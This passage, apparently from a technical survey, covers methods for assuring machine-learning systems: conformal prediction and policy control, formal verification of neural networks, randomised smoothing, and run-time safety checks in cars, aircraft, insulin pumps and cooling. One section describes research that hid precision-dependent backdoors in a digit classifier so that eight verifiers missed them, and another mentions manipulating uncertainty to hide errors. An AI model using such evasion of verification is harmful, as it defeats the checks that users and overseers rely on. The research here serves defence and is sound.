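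*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports worse results. Coverage for kidney-disease models fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% on another hospital's records, against a 90% target. For two of the models, at least 99% of the sets contained a single diagnosis, so they would almost never have prompted the clinic to ask a doctor. The study recommends using coverage as an immediate warning that a model is outside its valid range. As with missed tumours, however, a hospital can measure coverage only once it knows the correct diagnoses.

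In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the prediction sets grew on unfamiliar images, but not enough to maintain coverage, which fell from 90.4% to 84.2%. A separate rule determined when to accept the model's answer. On the original data, it accepted 32% of cases, and 98% of those answers were correct. On the new data, it accepted 12%, and 93% of those answers were correct. The remaining cases went to a specialist or were held back as unreliable.

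The person who receives a deferred case also needs a useful set of possible labels. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets from three deep learning models with several experts' labels for the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. Long sets may be less of a problem in clerical work. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* proposes giving human coders a set of possible cause-of-death codes to refine, with a 10% error target. This was also an experiment.

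Deferral is also open to abuse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while keeping its accuracy high. A lender could make its model uncertain about everyone in one neighbourhood and leave their applications waiting for review. Coverage would not reveal this, because every prediction set there would contain both answers and coverage would be 100%. A lender therefore also has to monitor how often it defers each group and what happens to those applicants.

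### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new decision policy can depart from a trusted one, whereas the methods above set a threshold on a model's answers. It caps each action's importance weight (its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the trusted one), then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1.

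The earlier lender's new rule would raise the approval probability from 0.2 to 0.6. A cap of 1.5 limits approval to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 and leaves refusal at 0.4. These sum to 0.7, so rescaling gives an approval probability of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A cap of 3 produces the new rule in full, and a cap of 0.5 produces the old one.

The lender chooses the cap by starting low and raising it in steps. At each step, it estimates the harm by reweighting the old rule's records, then adds a worst-case allowance for the next applicant. It stops before the total exceeds τ. In the earlier log of 1,000 applicants, 10% of those approved and 5% of those refused got into serious difficulty. With a tolerance τ of 7%, the lender would stop at a cap of about 1.15 and approve 37% of applicants.

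The guarantee is on average harm, with no separate δ, and it isn't exactly τ:

E[loss] ≤ τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε

Here ε is the relative change in the cap if one record were replaced by another. If ε were 1% in the lending example, the limit would be 7.9% instead of 7%. The proof also assumes that the old policy meets the tolerance, that the mix of applicants stays the same, and that the lender can compute the weights exactly. Prinster and colleagues say the exact weights are impractical to compute, so their experiments use approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

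In one experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three data sets, with a 20% limit on choices that broke an artificial constraint. It stayed within the limit while its prediction error fell, and in some cases it ended up with a lower error than the unconstrained version. A second experiment used a small language model to design sequences on a synthetic test meant to resemble protein engineering. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals were infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer trials. A 60% failure rate may be fine when failure means a wasted trial, but the result says little about tolerances suitable for patients or borrowers. (A third experiment, on medical question answering, tested the researchers' own extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise, not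 the cap.)

Prinster and colleagues suggest that if such methods become widespread, formal guarantees may allow wider use of machine learning in fields where liability or regulation has limited it, such as clinical decision support and financial services. None of their experiments involved a regulator or a deployed product.

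## Proving properties of trained neural networks

A clinic that has tested its classifier on 1,000 tumours can estimate how often the classifier will miss one, but it still doesn't know whether slightly brightening a particular scan would change the diagnosis. There are too many possible brightened copies to try each one. A *verifier*, the program that carries out formal verification, checks them all at once by analysing the network's arithmetic.

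A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. When it returns no answer, it has usually run out of time. A verifier is *sound* if it returns a proof only when the property is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property, given enough time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

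y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

The function max(0, z), known as a *ReLU*, returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Many image classifiers contain millions of them. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which passes a range of values through each step. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose for the proof. The first neuron reaches 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = 0, but interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

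The verifier can split the region at x = 0.5 and bound y on each half. On the left half, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1. On the right half, the first outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so y ≤ 1.5. Together these bounds prove the property. In this method, called *branch and bound*, the verifier computes a bound and, if it isn't good enough, divides the region and bounds each part.

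The true maximum is 1, because y equals 1 − x on the left half and x on the right. To prove y ≤ 1.1, the verifier would need three more splits, at 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. It could never prove y ≤ 1 with interval arithmetic, however many splits it made. If the engineer had asked for y ≤ 0.9, the verifier could have tried x = 1 and returned it as a counterexample.

Tighter bounds require fewer splits. *Linear bound propagation* expresses each bound as a linear function of x instead of a single number. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the first neuron's output is at most x, the line joining its endpoints, and the second neuron's output is exactly 1 − x. Adding them gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum, without any splits.

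In a large network, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs build up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would create 2³⁰⁷² parts. Verifiers therefore often split on neurons instead, with one branch for when the neuron's input is positive and one for when it is negative. (For the first neuron in the example, this is the same split at x = 0.5.) In the worst case, the number of branches still doubles with every neuron, so verifiers need good bounds to reduce the number of splits.

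### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150.

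The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But nearly a third of the problems involved tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and its results on other networks varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Input region | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counter­examples | Unsolved |
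|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of position and speed | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifier with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifier | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixel changes of five sizes | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
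| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In every row except collision avoidance, the property is that the label stays the same. VGG16 is far larger than the limit of 10,000 hidden neurons that Bensalem and colleagues gave in 2023, but the result covers only 18 problems, and in some of them only one pixel changes. The size of the input region and the network's design can matter more than the number of parameters. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign classifiers, which use weights of +1 and −1 to save energy.

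Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One set of classifiers in the competition was trained this way. When pixel values could change by up to 2/255, the standard-width network was correct on 84% of test images, and a verifier could prove that the label was both correct and stable on 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, these figures were 57% and 35%.

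Verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, at least once for an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than α,β-CROWN, but it received ten penalties on other problems. The designers of the transformer problems had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to catch. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

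### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a probabilistic guarantee for networks that are too large to verify. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a small share of the labels.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, the label stays the same for any change smaller than:

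radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The clinic has to estimate p from a sample because p is the share among all possible noisy copies. Unlike a verifier's proof, this guarantee therefore has a failure probability δ. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a scan "benign". At δ = 0.001, the exact binomial bound shows that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. With 100,000 copies that all agreed, the radius would rise only to 0.95. The clinic generates the noise itself, so it knows the samples are independent without assuming anything about its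 patients.

A radius of 0.62 allows one pixel value to change by more than half its range. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG16 image, each can change by only 0.0016, less than half of one standard brightness step. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not the original network, and in this example the procedure runs the network 1,000 times for every scan. More noise can increase the radius but also hides detail that the network uses.

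Two of the competition tools, NNV and n2v, offer a different probabilistic method, based on conformal prediction. NNV's developers say the method handles large networks and inputs better than their exact analysis does.

### Small pixel changes and pedestrians

An engineer can easily express "no pixel value changes by more than 1/255" as a set of inequalities. Nobody knows how to do this for "the image contains a pedestrian", because pedestrians vary too much in clothing, posture and lighting.

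The competition's object-detection problems therefore start from a given image and a small range of changes to it. The property holds if the detector still finds the same object in at least one place. Such a proof can show that slight camera noise won't make a detector stop detecting a pedestrian, but it doesn't help if the detector missed the pedestrian in the original image.

Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes to the input. One set of problems moves a camera through an indoor scene, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a generative network to produce the view from a car with a vehicle a certain distance ahead, then checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The input region is then a physical quantity, a range of distances, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real vehicle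 with an unusual load might not look like any of them.

### When the deployed network rounds differently

Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software and how many images the network processes at once.

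*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that disproved two verifiers' results. Some verifiers widen their bounds to allow for their own rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that this isn't enough, because the widened bounds are guaranteed to contain the exact result but not the deployed network's rounded result.

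To show that an attacker could exploit this gap, the researchers hid a detector in a network that reads handwritten digits. The detector is a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above, and its result determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong labels. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

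Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 winner. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, all eight caught the easiest and missed the hardest. The hardest order-dependent backdoor never activated in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, so the precision backdoor is the more worrying result.

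These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show that rounding often changes an ordinary network's answers. The danger is greatest for a firm that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. The firm can reduce the danger by fixing the precision, rounding rules and order of operations on the deployed machine, then computing the bounds in the same way. This is probably easier on a dedicated aircraft computer than on a cloud service that changes its hardware. Szász and colleagues don't provide a verifier that computes bounds this way.

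### Aviation

The best-known verification problems come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of advisories. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the relative position and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. One property to prove is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

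Early attempts to check ten such properties took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure doesn't necessarily mean two aircraft would collide, but it gives engineers an exact situation to investigate.

These proofs are easier to interpret than proofs about pixels, because distances and speeds mean something to a pilot. But each covers a single advisory and assumes the sensor readings are correct. To rule out a collision, engineers would also have to model how the aircraft move over a series of advisories and how pilots respond. Some verifiers can analyse a network together with a model of the machine it controls, but only for a limited period.

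Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied a second case. Its networks estimate how much longer a component will last, so that an airline can replace it when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule. One property requires the estimate to remain stable when between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5–40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a component wears, or to stay within an expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a realistic use case for future aircraft, not as a product in service.

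Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in April 2023. EASA issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and put more formal guidance out for consultation in November 2025.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee that two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlined what a standard would need before manufacturers could use machine learning in safety-critical systems. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator that August, gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE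 also lists a supporting document and an analysis of reinforcement learning as drafts due in June 2027.

ED-324 is a process standard that covers how a manufacturer develops a system and seeks approval for it. A proof about the network could be part of the evidence, but the manufacturer would still have to justify its choice of properties and input regions.

### How far can proofs reach into the physical world?

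Some AI safety researchers want to use proofs for much more than checking components. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) propose guarantees about what AI systems and machines do in the world. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Critics have made a five-part case against expecting such guarantees soon.

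Their first premise is that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof covered faults in the code, not the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of that risk.

Advocates of proofs reply that physicists already have exact laws for everything in ordinary experience. Engineers also have formal models of materials, fluids and circuits, which researchers are starting to translate into languages that proof software can check. But engineers fit most of these models to experiments instead of deriving them from basic physics, use different approximations for different jobs, and add safety margins for whatever the models leave out. This limits what a proof can show. For example, one set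 of problems in the 2026 competition involves checking whether a drone's controller is stable, but a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's physics replaces the physics itself, so a proof of stability applies to the imitation and not to the real drone.

The second premise is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, the critics argue, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The third premise is that nobody could collect the data needed to start such a simulation. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

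Advocates consider this a caricature of their proposal. A synthesiser that refuses to make known pathogens on a list needs a way to recognise their sequences, not a simulated body. More generally, advocates want engineers to design systems to be verifiable from the start, rather than to verify arbitrary systems. This is a good answer for the synthesiser, but only because it narrows the guarantee. A dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would still get through.

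The fourth premise concerns help from AI. The critics accept that AI will get better at finding proofs, but they expect the harder work of modelling the world and writing specifications to remain. Advocates expect AI to make verified designs quick and cheap. The competition supports the advocates on finding proofs. A team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second, solving 3,108 problems with no penalties. But other people had already written the specifications for all those problems, so the result is little evidence of whether AI can write them.

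Finally, the critics argue that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and the buyer of an online service can't inspect the machine at all. Advocates propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the factory had built it correctly. The digit classifiers with hidden detectors are a small example of the same problem, since the deployed network behaved differently from the one the verifier analysed, even though both had the same weights.

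One supporter of verified software also objected that proofs are much harder when a property depends on other systems. An engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the rule involves only things the program controls. To prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the engineer would first have to describe every way other systems can fail, including ways nobody has discovered.

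When pressed, one advocate said the aim was to protect software, cryptography and hardware against specified kinds of attack, not to prove that a brain-like AI will always act safely. That goal is much more plausible, but it doesn't cover an AI that does harm without attacking any of the protected systems. The same advocate acknowledged that this could be a huge problem.

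## Limits enforced while the system runs

Verifiers can prove little about a network large enough to drive a car, and even a perfect proof wouldn't cover the brakes or the road. Instead of proving the network safe, engineers can use a run-time limit, in which a simpler, trusted component checks each action the network proposes and a fallback takes over if the check fails. The safety argument then depends on the checker and the fallback, however large or erratic the network is.

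### A braking check

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the checker lets the network carry on only if the car could still stop before the nearest obstacle. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s²:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

This comes to 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m. If the checker starts an emergency stop when a stationary obstacle is 43.3 m away, the car stops just in time, whatever the network proposed.

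On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 m/s². It then needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop, and if it starts to respond 43.3 m from the obstacle, it hits it at 11.5 m/s, or about 42 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking is false. Checking the code again wouldn't help, because the code does exactly what its designers intended.

The engineers could assume 4 m/s² everywhere, but the car would brake almost 17 m too early on dry roads. They could also estimate the grip while driving, which makes the guarantee depend on the estimate. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) sketches, as a hypothesis to test, a system that switches between models for different road surfaces and uses the fallback while it is unclear which model applies.

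### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller can halt or steady it, and a monitor switches between the two.

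The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the machine is still in that controller's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the controller can recover. For a simple machine, engineers can find a quantity V, similar to energy, that falls whenever the safe controller is in charge and V is below some limit c. V therefore can't rise past c, and the machine stays in the region. The monitor enforces V ≤ c, with a margin for delay.

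For example, suppose a safe controller can rescue a balancing pole that has tilted by up to 20 degrees. If the monitor checks 50 times a second and the pole can fall at 100 degrees a second, the pole can move 2 degrees between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 18 degrees. (In practice the limit also depends on how fast the pole is falling.)

Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They ran the neural networks under Linux and kept the safe controller and monitor in an isolated part of the same chip, so that the fallback could also take over if a network's output came too late. They report that in both systems the fallback prevented faults caused by the networks. For the rover, they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles, because equations covering every danger a rover might meet are hard to write. Such limits come from the designers'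 judgement rather than from a proof like the one for V.

The safe controller doesn't need to do the same job as the learned one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A backup that only stops a delivery robot may be adequate for safety even though it can't make deliveries. *GURU* (2026) cites versions of the design for aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

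### Shields

A *shield* blocks or replaces actions using a model of the environment that engineers analyse in advance. In an example with invented numbers, a server hall must never exceed 30°C, and a learned controller makes one decision a minute. The hall warms by 1 or 2 degrees a minute when the chiller is off. The chiller takes a minute to start, and the hall warms by up to 2 degrees in that minute before it begins to cool.

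The program that builds the shield works backwards:

1. It rules out every temperature above 30.
2. It rules out 29 and 30 with the chiller off, because even if the chiller started immediately, the hall could reach 31 or 32.
3. It forbids leaving the chiller off at 27 or 28, because the hall could be at 29 or 30 a minute later.
4. At 26, the hall can reach at most 28 in the next minute, which leaves time to start the chiller, so there is nothing more to forbid.

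The shield therefore lets the learned controller keep the chiller off up to 26 degrees and turns the chiller on at 27 or above. A check triggered only when the hall reached 30 would turn it on too late.

Every action a shield permits must leave at least one safe way to continue, however the environment behaves within the limits of the model. The shield can fail if those limits are wrong, for example if a hall can warm by 3 degrees in a minute but the model assumes it warms more slowly. The model also has to be small. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each already have 10 billion combinations, so engineers usually simplify it.

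Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "the valve stays shut until the pump has stopped", which engineers write in a notation called temporal logic. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to changes an AI agent proposes to a cloud computing system. Its gate enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is safe remains probabilistic. Rule checks on generated text have the same difficulty.

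### Control barrier functions

Some decisions have no list of options, such as how hard to brake. For these, engineers can define a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and then require:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. If h is large, it can fall quickly, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h(0), then after t seconds it is at least h(0) × e^(−αt), which is always above zero. A function that makes this condition achievable is called a *control barrier function*. At each moment, a filter takes the actions that satisfy the condition and picks the one closest to the network's output.

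Let h be the distance between a moving car and a stationary obstacle ahead. As the car approaches, h decreases at the car's speed, so the condition becomes speed ≤ αh. With α = 0.3 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s reaches the limit 66.7 m from the obstacle. The car must then brake at 0.3 × 20 = 6 m/s², easing off as it slows.

With α = 0.5, the filter would not start braking until 40 m and would then require 10 m/s². The guarantee fails if the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², even though a car that braked at that rate from 40 m would stop in time. The proof requires that the machine can always carry out at least one permitted action. With α = 0.3 it can, but the filter intervenes at twice the necessary distance, because full braking takes only 33.3 m. Engineers could make the filter less cautious by subtracting the braking distance from h, but a good h is much harder to find for a machine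 with many moving parts.

### Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because test driving can't provide enough evidence of safety. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving. Testing for their target of one per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again.

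No car can avoid every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not cut in recklessly" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". The rule against hitting the car in front sets a minimum gap:

gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

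Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the front car's maximum assumed braking rate. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 47 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so the minimum gap is 22 m. If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

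The proof is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the required response. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the argument starts again from there. It assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. The choice of B also determines how much traffic a road can carry. In the example, with cars 5 m long:

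| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,667 |
| 10 m/s² | 27 m | 2,250 |
| No limit | 47 m | 1,385 |

If the designers assume the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could need 5 m more room than it has. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because setting each one means deciding which risks are reasonable.

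This rule can still work on a wet road. If both cars can brake at only 4 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of about 15 m and already has 22 m. But if only the rear car has poor grip, perhaps because of worn tyres, it needs about 40 m.

#### What RSS proves

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the model prevents collisions along a lane. It also produced code for comparing the model with simulated driving. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that in more general traffic, the proof requires other road users to obey constraints too.

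Mobileye sets a goal of "zero events" for the part of its system that makes driving decisions, on the grounds that a car following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) never causes an accident. This figure excludes crashes caused by other drivers or by perception errors, so it doesn't predict how often a car running RSS will crash.

Mobileye relies on testing and redundancy for perception. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The 2017 paper claimed that this approach could meet the one-in-a-billion target with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, because both subsystems would have to fail at once.

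Mobileye's later safety architecture requires an average time between failures at least as long as human drivers', according to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*. The company would also have to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. The required minimum is much less demanding than the thousandfold improvement Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted in 2017.

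### Aurora's invariants

Aurora operates self-driving trucks in the southern United States. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, the company's chief executive, Urmson (2024), argues that engineers should write the firm rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, directly into the system as *invariants*. The system learns everything else from examples of expert driving, because no simple rule can determine whether a truck should take a small gap in the next lane.

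Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that many times a second, the software proposes a range of manoeuvres, ranks them and follows the best one. It proposes only manoeuvres that the truck can physically perform. The ranking stage enforces more complex rules, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. Many of the invariants cover rare events with few examples to learn from, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway.

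A Simplex design separates the checker from the learned component, whereas Aurora's design puts at least some of the rules in the same ranking stage as the learned preferences, so a fault there could affect both. Bagnell describes an invariant as a property that holds at every step by induction. The RSS proof also works by induction, but Bagnell doesn't give a proof for Aurora's rules, and Aurora's public case rests mainly on testing.

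Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. On the tracks, the company collects data on situations it rarely or never sees on the road, such as a person lying in a lane. A separate fault-management system monitors the truck's hardware and software and can make the truck pull over.

According to Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, Aurora had 30 self-driving trucks when it reported its 2025 results, 10 of them fully driverless. Many of the trucks still carried a human observer because truck manufacturers required it. Aurora claimed more than 250,000 driverless miles since April 2025 and a perfect safety record.

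Even if "perfect" means no crashes of any kind, 250,000 miles is only enough to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about one per 83,000 miles. That distance is less than 1% of the 30 million miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say a company would need to match the human record on fatal accidents. The mileage also can't show how much of the "perfect" record is due to the invariants.

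### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin pumps limit the doses their software can order. In Tandem's Control-IQ system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm predicts the level 30 minutes ahead. The algorithm stops the background flow of insulin if it predicts a reading below 70 mg/dL. It can add a correction dose at most once an hour, and that dose is 60% of what the usual formula would give. If the pump loses the sensor signal for long, it returns to a rate the patient and doctor set in advance.

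Control-IQ, insulin-dosing software already in use, enforces limits while it runs, but it predicts glucose with a conventional model rather than machine learning. Although engineers can verify that the software never orders more than the maximum dose, they can't prove that the dose is safe, because illness, exercise and meals change how much insulin a person needs.

The evidence for safety comes from trials. In a six-month US trial published in 2019, 168 people used either the automated system or a pump and sensor without automatic control. The automated group's share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. The automated group also spent slightly less time with low blood sugar. This is better evidence than the simulated insulin dosing described earlier, but the trial tested the whole system rather than the limits alone. Manufacturers also publish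 results from their customers' pumps, but these usually have no control group.

### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

In 2018, Google and DeepMind described a learned system that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose one that met safety constraints. It discarded actions it was too uncertain about. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators, who could return to conventional control at any time.

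Google said energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% over several months. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported savings of 9% and 13% from live experiments at two commercial sites with reinforcement learning, a method that learns from the results of its own actions. These are the developers' own measurements. The published accounts describe engineering checks and measured results, but contain no proof that a room will stay below a given temperature. A check on commands can guarantee that the system never requests water above a certain temperature, but a pump could still fail.

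Cooling suits this approach unusually well because a large building warms slowly and the fallback, a conventional controller, was already running the cooling before the learned system was installed.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with neither can still crash because its logic is bad. Newer documents are meant to cover this problem and those specific to machine learning.

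ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it gives advice instead of binding requirements. It sorts AI components into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those they could cover with extra measures, and those they can't cover. The extra measures include a conventional supervisor that keeps the AI component's output within safe limits and a mechanism for switching to a backup. The technical report therefore treats the designs in this section as a way to use a component that engineers couldn't justify using on its own.

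ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle and supports them with evidence. A monitor or a redundant channel can be part of the safety argument, but the manufacturer has to show that it works.

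UL 4600 covers autonomous products, including trucks since its third edition. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites the standard as a good example of this approach. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a developer who relies on a braking check would have to defend the assumption of 6 m/s² as well as the formula. Aurora organises its safety argument as a safety case, which it says it must complete before it runs trucks without a driver.

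A checker can also reduce how much rigour the learned component needs, but only under strict conditions. ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement an integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the parts that meet it. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a manufacturer can lower the level by splitting a requirement between two channels only if each channel meets the requirement by itself. A learned driver that is safe only because a checker corrects it doesn't qualify. The proposed framework assigns safety to a simple mechanism and uses the main channel mainly for comfort.

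### Needless interventions

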